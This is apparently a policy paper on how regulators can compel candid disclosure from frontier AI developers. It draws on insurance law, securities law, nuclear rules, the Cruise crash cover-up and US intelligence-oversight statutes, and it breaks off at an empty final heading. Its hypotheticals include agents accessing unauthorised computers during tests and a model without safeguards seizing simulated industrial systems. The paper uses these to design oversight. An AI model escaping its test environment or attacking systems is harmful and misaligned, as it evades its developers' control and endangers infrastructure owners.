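For most of the twentieth century, anyone buying insurance in the UK had to disclose every circumstance that would influence a prudent insurer, whether or not the insurer asked about it. Many customers didn't know about this duty, but an insurer could reject their claim if they had left something out. The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 replaced it with a duty to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything to the insurer. In practice, consumers now have to answer questions carefully but needn't volunteer anything else.

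This works because insurers know what to ask. A motor insurer has years of claims data showing which facts predict accidents, while a driver may not know which ones matter. The 2012 Act also puts the risk of poor drafting on insurers. When a court decides whether a consumer took reasonable care, it considers how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. If the insurer asked a clear and specific question, the court presumes that the consumer knew the subject mattered.

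Businesses still have to volunteer information. Under the Insurance Act 2015, they owe the insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk. A business must disclose every material circumstance that its senior management knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed. Or it can disclose enough to alert a prudent insurer to the need to ask more questions. Either way, it must present the information clearly, so it can't hide a bad fact in thousands of pages.

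A frontier AI developer should be treated like a business buying insurance rather than a consumer. Its regulator has no long record of claims to show which facts predict a disaster, and the developer employs specialists to work that out. Parliament spared consumers the duty to volunteer information because they couldn't be expected to know what mattered. That reason is weak for a company that publishes its own list of dangerous capabilities.

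The comparison is imperfect because an insurer can refuse to give a customer the cover they want. A regulator that can't block a release has less leverage, which if anything strengthens the case for a duty to volunteer information. On some subjects, however, the regulator is as well placed as the motor insurer to know what to ask. It knows it wants to hear about training runs, safety tests and who can copy the weights, so a well-drafted question may be enough for these.

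The option of merely alerting the insurer would also suit AI. A developer could tell the regulator in two sentences that an agent had reached a computer outside the company during a test. The regulator could then use an information request to get the details, so the developer wouldn't have to write a full report on every minor event.

### How to draft a request

The steps below assume a power like Article 91. Officials elsewhere should check which of them their own law allows.

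1. Tell the company to preserve its records before asking anything else. AI agents produce enormous logs, and a company may delete them on a schedule. Article 91 doesn't mention preservation, so the Commission may need to demand the most important logs themselves with a short deadline.
2. State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and penalties. The purpose should be wide enough to cover every question, because a company can object to one that falls outside it.
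3. Define the important words. "Model" should include versions saved during training and versions without safeguards, and "company" should include subsidiaries and contractors working for it. Leave out "serious" and "material" unless the request says what they mean.
4. Set the period. It should run to the date of the reply, since otherwise the company can leave out anything that happens after it receives the request. Include events that happened earlier but that the company discovered during the period.
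5. Mention unreleased models expressly. In the EU a developer might argue that a model it never sold is outside the Act. Kwon and Casper think that the Act covers most models in internal use, because one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. No court has settled the point.
6. Ask for a list before asking for documents, so that the regulator chooses what to read.
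7. Add a catch-all question. "Is there anything else we should know?" is easy to answer with "no", and Article 91 requires a request to specify the information it seeks. A more specific version is: "Describe any other risk from your models that staff raised in writing with senior management during this period, and what management decided."
8. Require updates. Where the law contains no duty to correct earlier answers, the regulator can send the old answers back every quarter and ask the company to confirm or amend them. Under the UK's 2012 Act, a consumer who fails to respond to such a request from an insurer may have made a misrepresentation.
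9. Name who must sign. A senior manager responsible for safety should confirm the answers and list the teams consulted. The company then can't easily say later that its lawyers never spoke to the engineers.

Suppose a regulator wants to know about agents that escape from tests. A weak question would be:

> Have your AI models been involved in any serious security incidents this year?

A company could truthfully say no after an agent had entered a stranger's computer. It might not consider the incident serious because the agent did no damage, or it might take "your AI models" to mean the ones it sells. If it did say yes, it would have answered the question in one word. A stronger version would be:

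> List every occasion from 1 January 2026 to the date of your reply on which a model you developed accessed, or tried to access, a computer, account or network that you had not authorised it to use. Also list earlier occasions that you discovered during this period. Include unreleased models, tests and training runs, work by contractors, and attempts that failed or caused no harm. For each occasion, give the date, the model, the owner and country of the system affected, when and how you found out, whom you told and when, and what you changed afterwards. If you found no such occasions, say so. In either case, describe the records you searched and identify any relevant records that you did not search or no longer have.

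The company no longer has to judge whether an event was serious, and it can't leave out a near miss. The last two sentences deal with Virkkunen's problem of companies that don't know what their agents are doing. If a company reports no escapes after searching a tenth of its logs, the regulator can ask it to search the rest.

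## When silence or a partial answer is unlawful

How much a regulator learns from even a carefully drafted question depends on what the law accepts as an honest answer. Suppose a regulator asks what tests have shown about a model's ability to break into a water utility. The developer lies if it says every attempt failed when one succeeded. It tells a half-truth if it describes ten real failures and leaves out the eleventh attempt, which succeeded. If the regulator had not asked and the developer had said nothing, that would be a pure omission.

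Nearly all disclosure laws prohibit lying. They differ on whether they also prohibit half-truths and silence, and on whether a company is liable for an honest mistake.

### Securities law: half-truths but not silence

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that was about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

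Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits making false statements about securities or leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from being misleading. A separate rule, Item 303, requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their results. Moab argued that breaking Item 303 was enough to win under Rule 10b-5(b). The Court unanimously disagreed. A judge first has to identify a statement and then ask whether the missing fact made it misleading, so a company that says nothing does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required it to speak.

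The Court contrasted this with section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which does make companies liable for omitting a required fact from a registration statement, the document they file before selling securities to the public. It also noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce Item 303.

An AI law could easily reproduce Macquarie's problem if it requires developers to report dangerous test results but penalises only misleading statements. A developer that files a partial report may then be liable, while one that files nothing is not. The law therefore also needs a penalty for failing to report.

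An information request makes silence riskier. The Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing when the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. If a regulator asks for every cyber test and the developer lists nine out of ten, the list implies that there were only nine, which makes the answer a half-truth. Silence about anything outside the question remains a pure omission.

### Nuclear regulation: silence as a false statement

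The US nuclear regulator took a stricter view in a case about reactors at North Anna, Virginia. In 1970, a local geology professor told an engineer at the site that serious faulting was evident in the rock. The engineer didn't understand what this meant and never told his superiors at the Virginia Electric and Power Company, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). In April 1973, about a week after it began its own study of the fault, the company filed a safety report stating that faulting was "neither known nor is it suspected".

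A citizens' group complained to the regulator that August. Officials eventually concluded that the fault was inactive and let construction continue. But the Atomic Energy Act allows the regulator to fine a company or revoke its licence for a "material false statement". All parties agreed that the company had believed its statements when it made them.

The licensing board that heard the case found 12 false statements and imposed a $60,000 fine. It rejected three defences:

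- The company argued that its managers hadn't known about the professor's warning. The board treated the engineer's knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility whenever an employee or contractor failed to pass something on.
- The company hadn't intended to deceive anyone. The board replied that a fine can still deter ignorance, by making companies work harder to collect and report the facts.
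- Nobody had shown that an official relied on the statements. The board considered it enough that a staff member would, or should, have taken the information into account.

Appeals within the agency reduced the findings to seven and the fine to $32,500. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless held that silence about issues of major importance to a licence could be a material false statement, because it needed full information to do its job. The Fourth Circuit upheld that reading in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), finding it consistent with the Act's history and the agency's duty to protect the public.

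An AI regulator shouldn't count on "false statement" being read to cover silence, as it was for the utility. The utility was applying for a licence, and silence about a fault during hearings on the site means more than silence from a company that nobody has questioned. Since 2024, US courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. A legislature that wants to penalise silence should write that explicitly into the statute.

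The utility escaped criminal prosecution partly because the regulator's staff had known about the fault. According to a Justice Department memo quoted in a 2011 letter from POGO, a watchdog group, the company could have called almost the entire regulatory office to testify that they knew about it and had chosen not to halt construction. A regulator that learns something informally should therefore record it and decide promptly what to do.

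In 1987 the NRC wrote the principle into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, *Completeness and accuracy of information*. Whatever a reactor company gives the agency must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Where no other reporting rule applies, the company must also report, within two working days, any information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or national security.

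Companies objected that the duty was vague and that cautious firms would flood the agency with reports. According to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), the Commission answered that a company would have to report only what it had itself recognised as significant, not predict what officials might consider important, and that the agency could look for objective evidence of that recognition. This makes the duty easier to follow, but it excuses a company that fails to recognise significant information. The engineer at North Anna would not have triggered the duty, though the completeness rule would still have covered the company's statement that it knew of no faulting.

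The Commission also stopped applying the label "material false statement" to honest errors. Most people take the label to mean lying, and the Commission worried that fear of it would discourage companies from providing information. Companies that corrected an error before the agency relied on it would normally face no penalty. The eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (2026) contains the same two duties in a newer part of the NRC's rules, so the agency has kept this approach for almost forty years.

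### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials after the dragging, and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions, but not to mention the dragging themselves.

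| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What it left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | It paused the video at the impact, amid connection problems, and never resumed it. It sent a full copy about two and a half hours later. | The dragging, both in the meeting and in written reports due after one day and ten days. The 30-day report mentioned it. |
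| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permit | It emailed a summary and played a video. Several employees recalled the full video; the DMV said that the footage ended at the first stop. | The dragging, in the email and the meeting. |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | Employees said that they offered the video and the commission declined. | The full details, according to the commission. |
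| Mayor's office | It played, or tried to play, the full video. | Any spoken explanation of the dragging. |
| City transport, police and fire departments | It played the full video and discussed the dragging, according to employees. | No comparable omission. |
| News media | It showed a video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. | The dragging. |

Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video for the DMV, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. No one described the dragging to them. Two employees recalled someone saying that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", a technical term for a controlled stop, but even an official who knew the term wouldn't have learned from it that a woman was under the car.

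Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief after the DMV meeting. In one account, the colleague said, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The officials had little reason to ask about something they hadn't seen.

The law firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes them. It concluded that Cruise should have described the dragging even if the video had played perfectly. It also said that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

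In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the one-day report specifically required a description of events after the crash. Cruise described the accident but left out the dragging. It therefore answered a direct question with a half-truth, and sending the video that same day didn't correct it.

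The sanctions were as follows:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. The agency also required a plan to improve its reporting, as CarPro noted.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. They can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports.
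- The CPUC settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Fortune (2024) had reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000.

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a GM subsidiary. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. A regulator that can't restrict an AI developer's business would need much larger fines to have a similar effect.

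### The rules for AI developers

The main US criminal law on lying to the government is section 1001 of Title 18. It covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter, or conceals a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The NRC OIG's *NRC Senior Resident Inspector Found Guilty of Making False Statements* describes a case at North Anna in which a government inspector pleaded guilty to falsifying inspection reports.

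The law can apply even when a person had no obligation to speak and wasn't under oath. A developer can refuse to answer CAISI, whose testing is voluntary, but the developer's staff would probably commit a crime if they knowingly lied to CAISI.

Silence is harder to prosecute under section 1001, because courts have generally required that another law oblige the defendant to disclose the fact. Evasive answers can also go unpunished. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a perjury case, a lawyer asked a man whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He replied that his company had once had one, and did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the answer was true and the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer. Several appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to section 1001.

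Section 1001 doesn't ordinarily cover reports to a state agency, but California's SB 53 itself prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

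SB 53's rule therefore covers half-truths but, like Rule 10b-5(b), applies only when the developer has made a statement. The law separately penalises large developers for failing to report a critical safety incident, so silence about an incident can be unlawful even without the misleading statement that Macquarie requires. That duty does not cover every alarming test result.

New York's RAISE Act will prohibit materially false or misleading statements in developers' confidential risk summaries and incident reports, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). The EU goes further and can fine a developer for an incomplete reply to an information request, without showing that the omission made the rest of the reply misleading.

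| Rule | Half-truths | Silence when nobody asked | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b), US securities law | Prohibited | Not covered | Not covered |
| Atomic Energy Act, as the NRC read it in 1976 | Prohibited | Covered if important to a licence | Covered |
| 10 CFR 50.9, US nuclear rules | Prohibited | Covered if the company recognised the significance | Covered in information it provides |
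| Section 1001, US criminal law | Uncertain if every word is true | Only if another law requires disclosure | Not covered |
| SB 53's rule on statements | Prohibited | Not covered; separate reporting duties apply | Covered only if unreasonable |
| EU information requests | Prohibited | Not covered; separate reporting duties apply | Covered if negligent |

Rules in some other fields require more candour than most of these do. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance requires the government to correct its own misstatements, and UK regulators have fined financial firms for not volunteering information.

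### When public and confidential statements conflict

A frontier developer may describe the same model in a public safety report, a confidential filing and a presentation to investors. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, warn that courts may compare these documents. They cite *Shamoon v. GM*, in which investors sued over Cruise. The company had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, while reporting rules required it to describe what had happened. In an early ruling in March 2025, a judge compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps serious enough for key claims to proceed, including the claim that the company knew its statements were misleading. The ruling didn't decide whether the investors were right.

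Suppose a developer publicly states, "Our tests found no significant ability to attack industrial systems," but its confidential summary to California reports that a version without safeguards took control of 6 out of 40 simulated systems. The developer might argue that the public statement described only the released version. Readers would have no way to know that, and the confidential summary would show that the developer knew about the other result. State officials have both documents, so they should routinely compare them.

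Pao and colleagues advise companies to send all their AI statements through a shared review, and to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to measure against a legal definition. This is sensible advice for a company, but it could leave the regulator worse off, because the easiest way for a company to make its public and confidential documents agree may be to make the confidential ones vaguer. A regulator can limit this by asking for numbers, dates and model versions, which make it harder to respond with only a reassuring summary.

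### Testing an answer

Take the same developer and suppose a regulator asks, "What have your tests shown about this model's ability to take control of industrial equipment?" It replies:

> In May, we tested the model on 40 simulated control systems. It did not take control of any of them.

Both sentences are true. But the May test used the model with its safeguards on. In June, before sending the reply, the developer repeated the test with the safeguards off, and the model took control of six systems. The answer is a half-truth because the question covers all the tests and the reply implies that May's result was the only one. The developer could correct this by adding one sentence: "In June, without safeguards, it took control of six." The regulator could then ask for details.

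Changing the facts or the question changes the verdict:

- If the model took control of even one system in May, the answer is false.
- If it refused to attempt the task in May, the answer is still a half-truth even without the June test, because refusing to attack a system doesn't show that the model can't do it.
- If May's test was the only one and the model made a genuine attempt, the answer is complete, provided that the developer has described any limits that would change how the regulator reads the result.
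- If the June test took place after the reply, the answer was complete, and the developer must update it only under a duty to correct.
- If the regulator asked only what May's test of the model with safeguards had shown, the answer is complete and the June result is a pure omission. A rule like 10b-5(b) would allow it. Under a rule like 10 CFR 50.9, the developer would have two working days to report the June result once it recognised that the result mattered to public safety.

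## Intelligence oversight as a model

Federal law requires US intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their work, including planned work, and to answer the committees' questions. This duty is broader than that of US reactor companies, which only have to volunteer what they have themselves recognised as important. Like a developer with an unreleased model, intelligence agencies do work that journalists, customers and rivals can rarely see. The duty has existed since 1980, and agencies have broken it often enough to show where a similar duty for AI developers might fail.

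### What the law requires

The duties are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*. Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the House and Senate intelligence committees informed. Section 3092 puts the same duty on the head of each agency and on the director of national intelligence, who has also led the White House's Super Intelligence Force since October 2026. Section 3093 covers covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. Section 3091a, added in 2022, covers controlled access programmes, which are especially restricted intelligence work.

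| What Congress must hear about | When | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities in general | Continuously | Both intelligence committees |
| Significant planned activities | In advance, in writing | Both intelligence committees |
| Significant failures | No fixed deadline; in writing | Both intelligence committees |
| Illegal activities and any corrective action | Promptly | Both intelligence committees |
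| Covert actions | After the president approves them and before they begin, in writing | Both intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances |
| Significant changes to a covert action | As for a new covert action | As for a new covert action |
| A new controlled access programme | Before an agency sets it up | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and congressional leaders |
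| Anything else a committee requests | On request | The committee that asked |

The statute doesn't define "significant". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the report that accompanied the original bill, explained that a planned activity is significant if it has policy implications, for instance because it is very expensive or could damage relations with another country. Day-to-day work under an existing policy does not count as significant. Significant failures include major errors of analysis or prediction, breakdowns in technical collection systems, and leaks about sensitive sources. The committee also planned to tell agencies which kinds of activity it wanted to know about in advance, so they wouldn't have to guess.

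An agency has to notify the committees of an activity, but under Section 3091 it doesn't need their approval before starting. Giving notice can still change what an agency does. Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, told senators in 1980 that the committees' reviews had influenced how the agency carried out covert actions, and that the influence was "absolutely" beneficial.

The committees' power to request information supplements the agencies' duty to volunteer it. A committee that receives a brief notice can demand the whole file, including the agency's legal justification. The 1980 report stated that agency heads had "an affirmative duty" to keep the committees informed, beyond answering their requests.

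Both duties apply only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive sources and methods, or other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency could try to stretch this exception to cover most of its work, but section 3091 rules out the broadest argument for doing so, that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure.

The 1980 report expected agencies to use the exception only in extremely rare circumstances. In its hypothetical example, an ally has a spy in the cabinet of Ruritania and shares the spy's information on condition that only the president and the CIA director learn the source. The committees wouldn't ask who the spy was, which is the only detail they go without. But if Ruritania had invented the information and the United States suffered as a result, the committees would have every right to find out.

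For covert actions, the president must first sign a finding, a document stating that the action is necessary and important to national security. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code also allows for cases in which the president gives Congress no advance notice. In those cases, the president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. William Colby, a former CIA director, described to the Senate committee the kind of emergency he had in mind, in which a cable arrives in the middle of the night and somebody has to answer it within three hours. The law doesn't limit late notice to such emergencies or set a deadline for it.

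### The origin in atomic energy law

The phrase "fully and currently informed" comes from the laws Congress passed to govern atomic energy after the Second World War. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) listed among its purposes enabling Congress to be "currently informed" so that it could legislate further. Congress put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the technology and set up an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both chambers, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee fully and currently informed of all its activities. The Senate's 1980 report attributed the phrase to section 202 of the 1946 Act, although the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* dates this section to a 1954 rewrite.

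The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw a secret and urgent programme that depended on science few legislators understood, and AI now poses a similar problem for Congress. The committee did this well enough that the 9/11 Commission suggested it in 2004 as a model for intelligence oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

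The right to information was only one source of that power. The committee also had exclusive control over atomic energy bills, saw data that other committees couldn't, and vigorously demanded information from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress didn't design the committee to be so powerful, and attributes its rise to personalities and circumstances. A regulator that had the same legal right but used it timidly would probably learn much less.

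The committee was well informed but not neutral. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with almost all the progress in civilian atomic power. A regulator that works closely with AI developers could similarly become an enthusiast for what it oversees.

Senator Mike Mansfield cited the joint committee when he urged Congress to create a similar one for intelligence, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 through a resolution that reused the atomic energy wording. When the joint committee closed in 1977, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the committees that took over its work fully and currently informed. The commission, which requires complete information from reactor companies, therefore has a similar duty to Congress.

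### The Nicaraguan harbour mines

In early 1984, the CIA was supporting rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. Both committees knew about the programme, and Congress had limited its funding to $24 million. The agency then began mining Nicaragua's harbours.

The CIA later said it had told the House committee on 31 January and the Senate committee on 8 March. *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1984) reproduces a very different account by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman. He said the 8 March briefing consisted of "a single sentence in a two-hour Committee meeting", and an obscure one. The sentence named places in Nicaragua that now had magnetic mines but didn't identify who had put them there. The committee heard much the same sentence on 13 March, when the CIA was seeking another $21 million for the rebels.

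Senators discovered the CIA's role by asking. A senator on another committee had heard reports of damaged ships and asked about them. On 30 March, the CIA answered in a letter that mentioned "unilaterally controlled Latino assets". The intelligence committee's staff director had worked for the CIA for ten years and recognised the phrase as a sign of direct American involvement.

The committee's Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, had been defending the programme in the Senate. During the debate on the extra money, another member claimed that President Reagan had approved the mining. Goldwater had never heard of this and denied it, then learned the next day that it was true. In *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter*, Goldwater (1984) told the agency's director, William Casey, that this was "no way to run a railroad". The following day the Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution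 against funding the mining.

Casey told his staff on 12 April that the agency had met all its legal obligations in both letter and spirit. His position was weak, because mining another country's harbours was plainly significant and had already begun by 8 March. The argument for it was that the law explicitly counted every new covert operation as a "significant anticipated intelligence activity", while the mining was a new step in an operation that the CIA had already reported. The Senate committee's account identifies the meaning of that phrase as the point in dispute.

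Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman, but stayed after Casey apologised at a closed meeting on 26 April and accepted that he had not adequately informed the committee. One member, Jake Garn, disagreed that Casey had failed to notify them.

On 6 June, Casey and the committee's leaders signed a written agreement with the president's approval. It made several changes:

- A new step in an existing operation could be significant in its own right. Relevant factors included political sensitivity, possible adverse consequences, the involvement of US personnel, and approval by the president or another senior official above the usual level.
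- The committee would tell the CIA which other steps in each operation it wanted to hear about in advance. The CIA would also use its own judgement and report steps that the committee hadn't mentioned.
- The committee would receive specified written material with each finding, regular updates, and a full annual briefing on every covert action.

The agreement didn't solve every problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that, because of delays, the CIA could still start an activity before giving notice, so Casey agreed to fixed time limits. In October, the press revealed that the CIA had produced a manual for the rebels, parts of which could be read as calling for assassination.

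A more serious breakdown followed in January 1986, when Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and ordered Casey not to tell Congress. Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. In 1991, it rewrote the statute to require written findings and to prohibit findings that approve an action after it has happened, but it still didn't define "timely".

The mining case is more useful for AI. If the law requires notice only of new systems, a developer that keeps changing a system it has already reported can make the same argument Casey did.

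### The programme that Congress never heard about

Leon Panetta, who became director of the CIA in February 2009, learned from colleagues about a secret counterterrorism programme on 23 June and ended it. The next day he called an emergency meeting with the two committees, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Sources*. The programme had begun soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and no director had briefed Congress on it.

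The Los Angeles Times' *House committee investigating secret CIA counter-terrorism plan* described the programme as an effort to assemble paramilitary teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program* said the programme was never fully operational.

One explanation officials gave for the silence was that Vice President Dick Cheney had ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. According to WBUR (2009), Senator Dianne Feinstein said Panetta had told the committee that he had heard this. Senator John Cornyn agreed that the CIA should keep Congress informed, but suspected that Democrats were publicising the claim to protect House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had accused the agency of lying to her about waterboarding.

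The second explanation was that later directors didn't think the programme had developed far enough to justify a briefing. Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, gave this some support. In an interview quoted by the blog emptywheel (2009), he said the law may not have required notice. He called it "a judgment call", though he thought the CIA should have told Congress.

The word "anticipated" should have covered a plan to kill people abroad, since it is meant to ensure that Congress is informed before a plan becomes operational. But the statute let officials who had reasons to stay quiet decide whether to report. The committees could have demanded every document about the programme, but they had no reason to ask. They learned about it only because a new director disagreed with his predecessors. An AI developer could similarly decide, year after year, that a dangerous capability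 was too immature to report.

In July 2009, the House Intelligence Committee opened an investigation into how the intelligence agencies kept Congress informed (*Chairman Reyes Statement on Committee Investigation*). By the time the investigation ended in November 2010, the committee had examined 16 instances, under three administrations, in which agencies had not given Congress complete, timely and accurate information. Democrats led the investigation, and its details were classified, according to Government Executive's *Panel faults agencies on notification of secret activities* (2010).

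At least one known failure to report may have been an accident. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* quotes an earlier House report about a significant covert action that nobody had reported. The agency said the omission was inadvertent, but the committee still considered it a violation of the law.

The sixteen failures show that a clear duty and a permanent, specialised overseer aren't enough to ensure compliance. They don't give a failure rate, because the public doesn't know how many activities the agencies properly reported or how many failures the committee never discovered.

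### Correcting the record at the surveillance court

Agencies have a stricter duty to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The court usually hears only from the government, so no opposing lawyer can point out what an application leaves out. A regulator reading a developer's confidential report is in much the same position.

Rule 13 of the court's procedures requires the government to tell the judge immediately, in writing, if it discovers that a submission misstated or omitted a material fact. The government must also explain how the error happened and what it proposes to do with any information it collected as a result. The same rule requires it to report surveillance that went beyond what the court approved.

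The best-known breach concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI obtained four successive surveillance orders against him in 2016 and 2017, relying partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, FBI staff interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted parts of those reports. In two later applications, the FBI told the court that it had found the source "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention the contradictions. Regulators should fear this kind of half-truth most, because the omitted fact reverses the meaning of the disclosed one.

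In a December 2019 report, the Justice Department's inspector general counted 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The court publicly rebuked the FBI and ordered it to explain how it would avoid repeating them. The department later conceded that the last two orders had not been valid.

In many of these instances, FBI staff hadn't passed the relevant facts to the Justice Department lawyers who prepared the applications. The same failure occurred at North Anna, where the engineer never told his superiors about the professor's warning. A duty to correct works only if the people who sign a filing learn what the people doing the work have discovered. For an AI developer, this could mean having the engineers who ran a test check the company's earlier reports against any new result.

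### Whether telling eight people is enough

Restricted notice of a covert action may go to eight congressional leaders, commonly called the "Gang of Eight" (Congressional Research Service, 2019): the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the arrangement to the 1980 law.

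Critics object that a handful of busy politicians can't oversee something they aren't free to discuss with their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate committee, raised this problem in a handwritten letter to Cheney in 2003, after a restricted White House briefing on warrantless surveillance. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, since he couldn't consult staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. The programme was surveillance rather than covert action, but the restrictions created the same difficulty.

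The Nicaraguan case supports the objection. The CIA didn't use restricted notice for the mining, so the committee's staff were free to examine the agency's letter. It took a former CIA employee to see what the phrase about "Latino assets" meant, and a senator reading the letter alone might have missed it. Restricted notice also carries a political risk for the recipients, because the president can later claim that congressional leaders knew about an operation and didn't object.

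Defenders reply that without restricted notice, the president might tell nobody. The 1980 report argued that restricted notice preserves secrecy in very sensitive cases while letting the president consult experienced leaders before acting. A president who had to tell both full committees might use the provision for late notice instead.

Congress strengthened that reply in 2010 by limiting how long and how completely a president can restrict notice. The president must now give written reasons for a restriction and, within 180 days, either open the finding to every committee member or justify the restriction again. In the meantime, all members must be told that a restricted notice exists and given a general description of it. The president must also record which members received the notice and when.

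These changes deal with excessive secrecy, but they don't give the eight leaders anyone to help them understand what they hear. An AI regulator can avoid this problem by choosing its small group for expertise rather than seniority. Two engineers and a lawyer with security clearances could examine a dangerous test result better than eight politicians, and fewer people would know about it.

### What would work for AI developers

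Congress designed these rules for government agencies, but several of them would suit a private developer.

The 1980 law specified who in Congress had to be informed. Before then, the CIA had to report covert actions to as many as eight committees. Reducing the number to two made it easier to keep secrets and harder for an agency to claim that somebody in Congress must have known. An AI law should likewise name one office to receive reports, with its own secure channel. A developer would then have no excuse for sending an important notice to a general inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia.

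The word "currently" also makes the duty continuous. The duty applies without a product launch or an accident, so it suits internal AI systems that change a little every day. But "currently" is too vague on its own. The agreement of June 1984 suggests a way to make it workable. The regulator and each developer could agree in writing on which changes are significant, and revise the list every year. The developer would still have to report important matters that the list missed.

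Agencies must also give notice before they act. Laws that require only incident reports don't provide advance notice, because they apply after something has happened. A law could require a developer to notify the regulator before starting an unusually large training run, letting a model launch training runs by itself, or testing a model without safeguards on an internet-connected computer. If the law copied section 3091, the developer wouldn't need the regulator's approval, so it would lose little time. The regulator could use the notice to ask questions or send someone to watch.

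Restricting the audience would help with findings that are dangerous to spread. Suppose a model has discovered a way to take control of a water utility. The developer could tell the whole regulator that the model has this ability, but show the method only to a few cleared specialists. As with the spy in Ruritania, this would protect one detail without hiding the important fact.

The rules on controlled access programmes may be the most useful to copy. Under section 3091a of the U.S. Code, an agency can't set up or spend money on such a programme until it has notified Congress. Every year, it must also list which divisions of these programmes are active and which it has closed. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to register any project that it hides from most of its own staff, so the regulator could learn that a project existed without already having heard of it.

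### What would not work

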